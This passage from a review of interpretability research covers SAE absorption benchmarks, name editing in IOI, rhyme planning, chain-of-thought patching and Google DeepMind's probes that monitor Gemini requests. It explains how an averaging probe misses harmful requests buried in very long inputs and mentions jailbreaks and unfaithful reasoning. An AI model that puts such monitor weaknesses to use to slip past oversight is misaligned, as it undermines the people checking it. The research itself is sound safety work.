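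Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, adapted the measure into one of eight standard tests and applied them to more than 200 SAEs with seven designs. Their version drops the ablation and asks how much each latent adds along the probe's direction. If M is the contribution of the main latents and A is the contribution of the others, the score for a word is

A / (A + M).

For example, if the main latents add 3 units and the others add 1, the score is 0.25. A word scores 0 if the main latents account for the whole letter direction. The final score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

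This version works at every layer and includes partial absorption, but it no longer tests whether the model uses the absorbed information to spell. The published settings also set no minimum contribution and no limit on the number of absorbing latents, so many small contributions can add up to a substantial score. Later studies have used stricter settings, so percentages from different studies are not directly comparable.

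Once researchers had a quick automatic score, they could use it to compare SAE designs as well as to diagnose a fault. Comparing designs requires more of the test, because absorption could be a general flaw of SAEs even if the first-letter score were a poor guide to choosing an SAE for another purpose.

### Whether the cause is a hierarchy

The usual explanation of absorption is that one concept implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". If that is right, the same problem should affect any general concept with specific cases, such as female names. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent that responds to every female name except "Lily", because "Lily" has its own latent.

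*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) disputes part of this explanation, because many of the latents that absorb letters aren't special cases of the letter. They often respond to a word together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar", "hjem" and "zuhause". Since "zuhause" starts with Z, the meaning "home" doesn't imply the letter H. Others respond to a sequence of letters. For example, a latent for "st" anywhere in a token and a latent for "s" near the start both respond to "stasis", but each also responds to tokens that the other doesn't.

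On this account, absorption occurs when two concepts overlap and the SAE uses the more specific one for the shared cases. The account fits the artificial experiment in which an imperfect rule still produced partial absorption. It also implies a broader problem, because far more pairs of concepts overlap than form a strict hierarchy. Chanin and colleagues' proof covers only strict hierarchies, so it explains some of the absorption in real SAEs but probably not most of it.

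The same work found that a letter latent can miss a word for reasons other than absorption. Across SAEs, the absorption rate correlated strongly with the share of words on which the letter latent was inactive while an overlapping latent was active (0.95), but only weakly with the share of words that the letter latent missed for any reason (0.15). Among Indonesian verbs that the probe classified correctly, the letter latents missed 84 beginning with "ber-" and 243 beginning with "meN-", but only 1 and 6 of these were cases of absorption. The model encodes the first letter of these verbs weakly, so there was little for another latent to absorb.

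Related concepts are also harder to identify outside spelling. A common method treats one latent as a special case of another if it is active only when the other is. Cao and colleagues found a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", whose supposed special case responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was weakly active on these party names for no apparent reason. An absorption test for a new concept therefore needs independent evidence that the two latents share a meaning, which a dictionary provides for spelling tests.

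### Ten families of concepts

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended the test to ten families of concepts, each with 4 to 16 members: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. They used occurrences of the members in ordinary text instead of a spelling prompt. They trained a probe to detect each family in GPT-2 small, found the latents that best detected it, and measured how much of the family's direction other latents supplied.

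The researchers compared three existing SAE designs with their own, SASA. TopK SAEs allow a fixed number of active latents per token, and BatchTopK SAEs fix only the average number. Matryoshka SAEs train smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by themselves, so the general latents have to work without the specific ones. SASA replaces single latents with groups of six directions. A group can represent months or weekdays arranged in a ring, which a single direction cannot.

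The table gives the average absorption, in per cent, for dictionaries with 24,576 directions. Lower is better.

| Design | Letters, L0 = 60 | Letters, L0 = 120 | Letters, L0 = 240 | Families, L0 = 60 | Families, L0 = 120 | Families, L0 = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.6 | 21.7 | 23.1 | 49.2 | 52.7 | 54.3 |
| BatchTopK | 9.1 | 25.3 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Matryoshka | 17.9 | 37.5 | 52.1 | 32.0 | 46.4 | 59.4 |
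| SASA | 10.7 | 11.3 | 21.5 | 5.5 | 23.9 | 45.7 |

The three existing designs had more absorption on families than on letters at every setting. This is good evidence that absorption isn't specific to spelling or the spelling prompt. If anything, the letter test understated the problem for these SAEs.

SASA's advantage on families comes partly from how the test counts units. A SASA group of six directions counts as one unit, while each latent in the other designs counts separately, so each SASA unit has more room to represent a family. But SASA still did better in another test, where every design could use up to six directions to identify which member of a family was present. It was right 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best of the other designs. SASA was slightly worse at preserving the model's predictions, and automated descriptions of its groups were less accurate.

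These families are still much simpler than the concepts people most want to detect reliably. Chanin and colleagues were concerned about latents that seem to track bias or deception. Unlike the seven weekdays, deception has no fixed vocabulary, and it may be apparent only from several sentences taken together. The theory suggests that a general "deception" latent could fail to fire in some cases because latents for specific kinds of lie fire instead, but neither the letter test nor the ten families can show how often that happens.

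### Rankings that change with the concept

The same results count against using the letter score to choose between designs. At this dictionary size, Matryoshka had the most absorption on letters at all three values of L0, but on families it had the least of the three existing designs at an L0 of 60 or 120. Someone who used the letter score to choose an SAE for studying months and countries would have rejected the best of those three.

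The evidence for that reversal is not very strong, because each figure averages only three training runs and the family scores varied a lot between them. For example, the TopK score for families at an L0 of 120 has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. The letter differences are more reliable.

Dalili and Mahdavi's own design provides a second example. When they reduced its groups from six directions to two, keeping 120 directions active in total, letter absorption rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%, but family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%. With a smaller dictionary and 30 active directions, the same change lowered letter absorption from 14.9% to 7.7% and raised family absorption from 7.9% to 19.3%. A developer who adjusted this design to reduce letter absorption could have increased family absorption without noticing.

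Even on the first-letter task, studies rank SAE designs differently. Cao and colleagues tested SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with an L0 between 32 and 80, and found that Matryoshka had less letter absorption than TopK. Dalili and Mahdavi found the reverse at layer 7 of the same model. They also found that absorption in the existing designs usually increased with L0, whereas Chanin's and Karvonen's groups found that it decreased. The studies differ in layer, training and scoring rules, and nobody has isolated which of these explains the conflicting results. For now, a claim that one design absorbs less than another should specify the layer and the L0.

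### Comparing the letter score with other tests

SAEBench allows a broader comparison because it applies several tests to the same SAEs. Sparse probing finds the single latent that best detects a labelled concept, such as a person's profession or the sentiment of a review. Another test measures whether one fact can be changed without disturbing a related one, for example whether the model can be made to place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken there. A third measures whether ablating a few latents removes the gender cue from a classifier that confuses profession with gender. An unlearning test checks whether dangerous biological knowledge can be suppressed while other knowledge stays intact.

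Some of the results support the letter score. In Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka had the least letter absorption. It also did best at sparse probing, at changing individual facts and on both tests of whether separate concepts have separate latents. Yet it was worse than TopK and BatchTopK at reconstructing the activations, so the usual measure for comparing SAEs, unlike the letter score, did not reflect its strength on the other tests.

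How well an SAE reconstructs activations can be a very poor guide to how well it recovers features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on artificial activations made from known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Cao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in GPT-2 small, where the Matching Pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction but did much worse than TopK on letter absorption.

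But the letter score doesn't consistently match the results of the other tests. The original SAE design, ReLU, had the most absorption. Yet a ReLU SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 had the best sparse-probing results in the benchmark, and the design was comparable to the others at unlearning. Matryoshka's advantage in removing the gender cue disappeared in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because small models represent concepts such as professions less robustly. If so, that is also a reason to be cautious about the rankings from GPT-2 small.

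The best dictionary size and L0 also depend on the test. Increasing the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved reconstruction and made individual latents easier to describe. It also worsened absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka. Raising L0 reduced absorption, while lowering it often made latents easier for people to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues consider an L0 of 50 to 150 a reasonable compromise. They decline to combine the tests into an overall score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

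A low letter score may be a useful warning that general latents have gaps, and in Gemma-2-2B the score correlates with success on several related tests. Those tests resemble the letter test, since most of them measure whether a few latents capture an already labelled concept. They are weaker evidence of how useful an SAE would be for a practical job, especially as Karvonen and colleagues report that simpler methods outperform SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks.

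### Editing names in the IOI task

Another way to judge an SAE is to build the features it ought to find and compare them with the ones it does find. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. They described each prompt by the repeated name, the other name and the order in which the two appear. To get a feature for "the other name is Mary", they averaged the activations over all prompts where this was true and subtracted the average over all prompts.

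These supervised features made it easy to edit the model's activations. To change Mary to Alex, the researchers subtracted the Mary feature and added the Alex feature. They counted an edit as successful if the model then gave the same answer as when they patched in activations from a prompt that contained Alex. They made the same edits with SAEs by removing one latent and adding another, and checked that the edit hadn't overwritten the whole activation.

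The results depended on the SAE's design and its training data. Among SAEs trained only on IOI prompts, TopK and a newer design called Gated came close to the supervised features at editing, especially when the researchers could pick the best latents for each edit regardless of what they seemed to represent. SAEs of the original design were much worse. Original-design SAEs trained on general web text were worse still, and replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions made the model worse at the task.

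Many latents in the web-text SAEs nevertheless had clear interpretations, with F1 scores above 0.8. A latent can therefore match a concept well without giving good control over it. The researchers also saw SAEs split what seemed to be a single concept among many latents, which makes the concept harder to edit with just two latents.

This is only partly encouraging for SAEs. The successful ones were trained on the same narrow set of prompts they were tested on, and the TopK version had three active latents per activation to match the three attributes. Nobody can prepare an SAE that way for a behaviour whose important attributes are unknown. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are heavily templated and that someone has to identify the right attributes first. Their experiment also doesn't compare these results with letter absorption, so it can't show whether an SAE with a better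 letter score would be easier to edit with.

### Detecting harmful intent

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's refusals. The team kept some jailbreaks out of the training data to see whether a detector would still work on unfamiliar ones.

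The SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which were nearly perfect and took little compute to run. The team had good reason to expect SAEs to help. An ordinary linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, including patterns that distinguish the training examples only by accident. A probe restricted to a few interpretable latents should have fewer opportunities to do that, so it might generalise better. Partly because the SAE probes did worse, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, and it later turned towards proxy tasks.

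Smith and colleagues noted that seemingly interpretable latents often miss many cases, and they listed absorption among the known problems with SAEs. But a missed prompt isn't enough to show that absorption caused the poor results. To establish this, researchers would have to find prompts on which the "harmful intent" latent is inactive, show that a more specific latent supplies the harmful direction instead, and check that this latent affects the model's behaviour. If no other latent supplies that direction, the SAE may have failed to reconstruct it, and a design with less absorption wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

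Kantamneni and Engels (2025) reached a similar conclusion on a wider range of classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They chose conditions in which interpretable latents ought to help, such as scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differs from the training data. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they looked harder for a strong alternative. For example, SAEs seemed good at exposing misleading correlations in a dataset, but simple methods turned out to do about as well.

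That experience is relevant to benchmarks that compare SAEs only with one another. A new design may halve letter absorption and still be worse than a linear probe at every task someone would use it for. Kantamneni and Engels suspect that better reconstruction has the same limitation.

These negative results apply most directly to concepts that researchers already have labelled examples of. SAEs don't need labels, so they may still be useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. The letter test can't measure that ability, because it only covers 26 concepts known in advance. An SAE could represent all 26 perfectly and still have no latent for an unexpected pattern in the model's behaviour.

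## Explaining outputs of many tokens

Nearly all the experiments so far measure a single token, such as a name, a number or the letter of a multiple-choice answer. In a longer answer, the probability of each token depends on the tokens already written, so the probability of the whole answer is a product. For a prompt p and an answer of n tokens,

P(t₁ … tₙ | p) = P(t₁ | p) × P(t₂ | p, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | p, t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

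An ablation changes how the model computes each token's probability and, if it changes an early token, also changes the input for every later one. Suppose a researcher ablates one head and a model's story about a wedding becomes a story about a funeral. The head may have mattered in every sentence, or it may have mattered only for one word in the first sentence, with the rest of the model continuing from that word.

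### Measuring the effect on a whole answer

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) proposes two scores that extend activation patching to longer answers. Both use KL divergence to compare the intact model's predictions with those of the altered model. Next-token patching feeds both models the expected answer instead of their own outputs and adds up the divergences between their predictions at each position. Joint-token patching compares the probabilities that the two models assign to every possible complete answer.

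For example, suppose a model answers "17 + 25 =" with one token per digit, and the intact model starts with the correct "4" 90% of the time and "3" 10% of the time. Next-token and joint-token patching both compare the predictions for the first digit. For the second digit, next-token patching compares only the predictions after "4", while joint-token patching averages the comparisons after "4" and after "3", with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

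An exact joint score soon becomes impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a three-token answer has 2.5 billion possible two-token openings, so researchers would have to estimate the score from a sample. Sun used next-token patching for the arithmetic experiments.

Neither score uses text written by the altered model. Even joint-token patching takes its openings from the intact model. This keeps the inputs comparable, but it misses the kind of drift that turned the wedding into a funeral. To observe that drift, a researcher has to let the altered model write its own answer and then judge the result.

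Open-ended text also lacks an expected answer and an obvious matching prompt for comparison. Sun therefore pads the prompt with blank tokens to the length of the model's own response, stores the activations, and patches them into a run on the response. This finds the components the model needs to reproduce what it wrote, compared with having written nothing. The contrast is very broad, so the circuit probably includes components that handle grammar and vocabulary in general, as well as those that determined the content.

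### Circuit stability and compounding errors

Sun is mainly interested in circuit stability, which is how consistently a model uses the same circuit across different versions of a task. Sun scores each connection by how much ablating it changes the result, ranks the connections for each version, and calculates the correlation between the rankings. A model counts as stable on a task if the average correlation exceeds a chosen threshold for every division of the task into versions that the researcher considers.

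Sun tested Gemma-2-2B on sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. The circuits fell into roughly five groups at a threshold of 0.6, but all 64 formed a single group at 0.4. At 0.6, sums with a longer first number were in a different group from sums with a longer second number, although the order does not change the answer. This split is consistent with the model's accuracy, which was generally higher when the first number was longer, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. A study of one-digit sums would have missed both the split and the difference in accuracy.

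Within a group, accuracy fell smoothly as the numbers got longer. Sun fitted a curve in which small errors compound, and it explained over 99% of the variation. The close fit is less impressive because the curve has three adjustable parameters and each fit covers at most eight lengths.

Compounding errors are a more serious problem for prose. Suppose a circuit produces the same token as the full model 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. It will reproduce a 200-token output exactly with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To reproduce the output exactly 90% of the time, it would have to match the model on 99.95% of tokens.

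Exact match may be the wrong standard, though. A circuit that outputs "large" where the model outputs "big" fails the test, even if the two texts mean the same. Leaving out the "not" in a medical instruction is also a one-token error, but a far more serious one. Errors are also unlikely to be independent. Many tokens are almost determined by the words before them, so mismatches will be concentrated where several tokens are plausible, and one mismatch can cause the two texts to diverge.

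Researchers can instead choose one property of the finished text and test what controls it. Rhyme is convenient because they can check it with a pronunciation dictionary, and because a good rhyme may require preparation earlier in the line.

### How a Claude model chose a rhyme

The best-known study of rhyme uses attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others when a model produced a single token. To build one, researchers first train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Its features can therefore replace the MLP's neurons in a more interpretable "replacement model".

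The replacement model is imperfect, so the researchers add error nodes that correct the transcoder's errors on the given prompt. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. The direct influence of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight. The researchers remove the weak influences, label the remaining features and group those with similar meanings. The resulting graph describes the replacement model, so they treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by changing the same features there.

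(The term is not used consistently. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applies it to a graph that shows how much each generated token depends on the prompt and on earlier output, without identifying internal features.)

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only at the last word.

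When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and built a different sentence around it. Suppressing the features for both words and activating one for "green" changed the probability of the last word only when they did it at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

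A second graph, for the word "like", showed that the "rabbit" features also promoted features for making a comparison. So the planned ending influenced the wording several tokens earlier. This is good causal evidence that the model planned ahead in this poem. It is much less informative about how often the model plans, since Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the transcoder may have missed the plans, or the model may not have planned ahead.

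They similarly warn that the method as a whole gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. Even then, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, the graphs also don't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. In their example about opposites, the "opposite" features seemed to influence "large" by redirecting attention, which the graph could not show.

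### Whether the rest of the line prepares for the rhyme

Three studies from 2026 looked for similar planning in models whose weights are public. Two of them distinguish forward planning from backward planning. In forward planning, the model represents a later word in advance, and this representation causes it to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also influences the words in between, so that they lead up to the planned word.

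Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why both matter. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas". But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was called, so the early representation of Austin isn't evidence of backward planning.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They wrote first lines that ended in ten different rhyme sounds and averaged the activations for each sound. Adding the difference between two of these averages to the activations at a single token, such as the last word of the first line, could switch the rhyme in the next line. One Gemma model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "-ight", it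 wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second line, and asked the model to complete what was left. If the wording of the second line leads towards a rhyme, the model should often choose a word with the intended sound even without seeing the first line. Every model did so more often than chance, and lines written under steering favoured the new sound about as much as ordinary lines favoured the original one. Maar and colleagues conclude that such planning is universal in models with at least a billion parameters.

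Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about backward planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders to find the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, suppressed them, and activated the features for another sound. In the larger models, about 40% of couplets then ended in the new rhyme, and up to 60% matched its vowel. Without any intervention, the largest model rhymed about 60% of couplets correctly.

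Steering the model towards a new rhyme also changed the words leading up to it, but those changes didn't seem to make the rhyme any easier to produce. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new sound while it finished either the original second line or the one written under steering, and it produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases. Their graphs suggest a simpler process, in which the model writes most of the line without a plan, detects that the line is about to end, and only then looks back for the sound it needs.

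Differences between the two tests may explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen were still pushing the model towards the new rhyme when it chose the last word, and a strong push could produce that rhyme whatever words came before. The test by Maar's group was more sensitive because it removed both the push and the first line, so only the words of the second line could favour the rhyme.

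However, it may also count staying on topic as planning. "Night", "light" and "bright" share a topic as well as a sound, so a second line on the same topic would be more likely to contain "-ight" words even without planning. Steering towards a new sound only partly solves this problem, because the average of many lines ending in "-ight" may also carry their typical topics. A fairer test would use rhyming words with unrelated meanings and compare the results with those for unrhymed second lines on the same topics.

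Both studies did find signs of planning over a few words. In one Gemma model, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect to two attention heads, which accounted for 59 to 93% of it in four examples. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affected the choice of word only near the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen found that in a minority of couplets, their larger models activated a feature for a particular rhyming word slightly early, such as one for "night" before writing "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in simple prose stories, larger models were more likely to write a whole phrase that suited the word.

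The evidence for backward planning is clearer in an even shorter task. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because the next word is "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reliably chose "an" when needed, and the two smallest always chose "a". Ablating the features for the planned word made "an" less likely but hardly affected "a", which is the more common article and probably the model's default. Multiplying these features by five made "an" more likely in the mid-sized models as well, even on prompts they had got wrong. Those models seem to have part of the mechanism but not to use it consistently.

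Maar and colleagues also found that steering models towards a different answer to a question changed their choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models tested, including the small ones. This is compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that their smallest models fail to choose the right article without steering. But it means that the apparent minimum size for planning depends on whether researchers test what a model can be made to do or what it usually does.

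### Where the model keeps the rhyme

If a model stores its plan at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to, changing the activation there should change the rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested this in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They used pairs of first lines that differ in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and patched activations from one into the other. If the model then rhymed with "fear" after reading "fright", the patched activation had determined the rhyme.

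The table shows how often this happened when they patched every layer at one token.

| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only the largest Gemma model depended on the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the influence of the last word fell sharply around layer 30, while the influence of the line break rose to a peak of 63%. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the last word to the line break. Patching only those heads produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, whereas patching random sets of heads had no effect.

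In the largest model of each family, a linear probe could predict the rhyming word much better from the activation at the line break than from the activation at the next token. But in Qwen and Llama, patching the line-break activation had almost no effect, so the probe results alone would have given the wrong impression. Researchers also found in one-token tasks that probes can detect information the model doesn't use.

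The patching estimates use only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each, and the 63% figure has a 95% interval from 48 to 78%. But a larger steering experiment gave the same pattern in the biggest model of each family. Maar's group also found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma-3 27B and in Gemma-2 9B, a model that Ma and Rui didn't test. Since the 9-billion-parameter model has the mechanism and much larger Qwen and Llama models don't, size alone can't explain which models have it.

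This affects how to interpret the steering results at the last word. Changing the activation at "fright" to resemble "fear" is close to changing the word itself. The model might not plan, and instead look back at that word when it needs a rhyme. Maar and colleagues count successful steering at the last word as forward planning, but Ma and Rui describe the same result as continued reliance on the rhyme word. An effect at the line break is stronger evidence that the model has prepared something, though it may have stored only the sound. Ma and Rui did not test whether the stored rhyme shapes the words in between, and the prompts they list already include the first few words of the second line.

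Writing a couplet is itself a simple task, and researchers chose it for much the same reasons as indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt has a fixed form, the important word comes at a predictable place, and a program can check it. The couplet adds a gap of about eight tokens between the start of the line and the rhyme, but the model doesn't have to organise an argument or keep a plot consistent.

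Some evidence suggests that the mechanism is specific to the task. The heads that transfer the rhyme in Gemma-2 9B contribute little when the same model answers questions, where another head seems more important. Hanna and Ameisen found different circuits for choosing an article and for completing a couplet. Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text, and the probes predicted a token eight positions ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. A model could still plan the subject of a sentence without fixing its eighth word, so this result doesn't rule out planning in prose, but the evidence from couplets can't be assumed to apply there.

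### Patching a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. It can run to hundreds of tokens, but the answer is often a single number that is easy to check. Researchers can therefore study a long output without judging every sentence. But deciding which intermediate tokens to examine is difficult.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, examined all of them. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, 32 arithmetic word problems. One version of each prompt included an example with written reasoning, and the other an example with only an answer. Both examples used the phrase "The answer is" so that the researchers could find the point where the model commits to an answer.

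For each token of the written reasoning, they took the output of one attention head and inserted it just after "The answer is" in the run without reasoning. They repeated this for every head, and grouped the results by part of speech to reduce the noise from individual words. They measured how close the model's predictions came to those it made after reasoning. They also calculated how much of the right answer's margin over its strongest rival the patch restored:

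(M_patched − M_direct) / (M_reasoning − M_direct).

If the margin is −2 without reasoning and 3 with it, a patch that raises the margin to 1 recovers 3 of the 5 points between them, so it scores 0.6. This score resembles the faithfulness ratio for circuits, but its baseline is a run without reasoning.

No single head had a meaningful effect, so Dura and colleagues selected the most influential heads for each part of speech and patched them together, using each head's output from the kind of word where it had worked best. This moved the model towards its behaviour after reasoning, while random activations didn't. Setting the selected heads to zero also disrupted the model's answers and its ability to keep the example separate from the question.

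Activations from a different problem had a weaker but noticeable effect. They can't have contained the solution to the new problem, so part of what the heads carry must be more general, perhaps a tendency to produce a number in the right form. The method measures how the reasoning tokens affect one prediction, so it doesn't explain how the model wrote the reasoning. It also takes about 30 seconds per token of reasoning in a model with only half a billion parameters, or nearly 50 minutes for a 100-token chain.

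Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, let the patched model keep writing. They used 1,319 maths problems from GSM8K, a standard test. For each problem, they stored the activations from the model's written reasoning, then asked the model to answer the same question without showing any steps. They replaced the activation at the last token of this second prompt with one from the reasoning, at the same layer, and recorded whether the model then gave the right answer. They repeated this for every token of the reasoning at about half of the layers.

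| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer with written reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Right answer when asked for the answer alone | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Right answer after at least one patch | 99.5% | 99.7% |

Llama got about 200 problems wrong with written reasoning, and some patch led to the right answer for all but six of them. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the activations often contain enough information to solve a problem even when the written reasoning goes wrong.

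The bottom row of the table overstates how certain this is. With a 150-token chain and 16 layers, there are 2,400 possible patches for each problem in Llama, and only one has to produce the right answer. A typical patch worked about a quarter of the time. When the researchers replaced the activations behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still led to the right answer. This control shows that the content of the activation usually matters, but it doesn't show how often a model would reach the right answer at least once by reasoning through the same problem 2,400 times.

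The pattern of successes also suggests another explanation, that the patches may often prompt the model to start reasoning again rather than give it a solution. In Llama, patches from the first quarter of the reasoning worked 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter, although the solution should be more complete by then. Activations from verbs worked much better than those from the numbers in a calculation. Patches also succeeded far more often when the patched model wrote out its full reasoning despite being instructed not to (62.5%) than when it gave only an answer (10.8%).

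Another result supports this. When Mehrafarin and colleagues allowed long responses, a single choice of early token and layer was enough to solve up to 80% of the problems, close to the 84.6% that Llama achieves when asked to reason normally. When they allowed fewer than 25 tokens, which leaves little room to reason, patches from the last quarter did best, but only after a search over at least 50 combinations of token and layer. Some late activations probably do contain the answer or something close to it.

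Patching in activations from a different problem, as Dura's group did, would help distinguish between the two explanations. If an early activation from a question about eggs makes the model solve a question about trains, it must carry an instruction to reason rather than the solution. If it works only for the original question, the claim about hidden solutions becomes much stronger.

### What carries over from one-token work

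The basic interventions needed little change. Researchers still patch or steer an activation at a chosen token and layer, and they used path patching to identify the heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma-3 27B, much as they had for the IOI circuit. Probes also work on longer text, with the same weakness as before. Attribution graphs needed no change either, but each one still explains only one token, so Lindsey and colleagues needed one graph for "rabbit" and another for "like".

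The measures of success had to change more. A logit difference can compare "rabbit" with "habit" at the end of a line, but it can't score all the lines a model might write, so the rhyme studies generated many complete lines and counted how many had the intended sound. Maar's group had to run another test without the first line to find out whether the intermediate words mattered. Dura and colleagues had to combine activations from several points in the reasoning because no head had much effect alone.

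Researchers also need a way to decide which tokens to explain. The rhyme is an obvious choice in a short poem, but a 300-token explanation has no equivalent. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, consider tracing every token of a long chain of thought to require too much computation. In each sentence, they look for tokens where the model was uncertain and a replacement would change the rest of the sentence or what follows it. They build a small attribution graph around those tokens and compare the sequence of graphs with the model's representations of the written sentences. A large mismatch suggests that the written reasoning does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

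Shen and colleagues report that this method detects unfaithful reasoning better than earlier methods on four datasets. But it produces only a score, which doesn't explain what the model did instead. It could also miss decisions the model made confidently, because it starts by discarding the tokens with the least uncertainty.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest another approach for behaviour that doesn't depend on one token. A researcher could find a direction in the activations that represents an action, such as refusing a request, and trace which features contributed to it. The researcher wouldn't have to choose between "Sorry" and "I can't" as the token to explain, but would still need evidence that the direction causes the refusal. The approach also wouldn't explain the wording of the rest of the reply.

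None of these studies provides a circuit that can write a whole passage as the full model would. They explain particular choices within a text, such as a rhyme, an article or a final number, and leave most of the other words unexplained. There is also no established way to combine hundreds of one-token graphs into an explanation of a passage. Adding up the influences in each graph would miss how the model's earlier words affect its later ones. If researchers instead alter the model and let it write freely, it is hard to tell which later changes the intervention caused directly.

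## Long inputs and models in use

A long input makes a model harder to explain, even when the answer is short. An indirect object identification (IOI) prompt has about fifteen tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.5 models accept about a million. The entity-binding mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied still operated in texts of 10,000 tokens, but most of that text was irrelevant filler, which varies much less than the documents and conversations people give to deployed models.

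### Probes that monitor requests to Gemini

The clearest evidence on input length comes from probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose probes mainly for their low cost. Gemini computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little cost, whereas checking every request with a second language model could double the total.

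A prompt has one activation per token, but the probe must give a single score for the whole prompt. The simplest design scores every token and takes the average:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the activation at token j, w is a set of learned weights and n is the number of tokens. The probe flags a prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short, and chose the thresholds on short prompts too. To make long test prompts, they surrounded harmful and harmless requests with code from public repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

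The averaging probe missed 99% of the long harmful prompts. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores 4 and every other token scores −1. The average is 1.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens, but in a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is almost exactly −1, the same as for harmless text.

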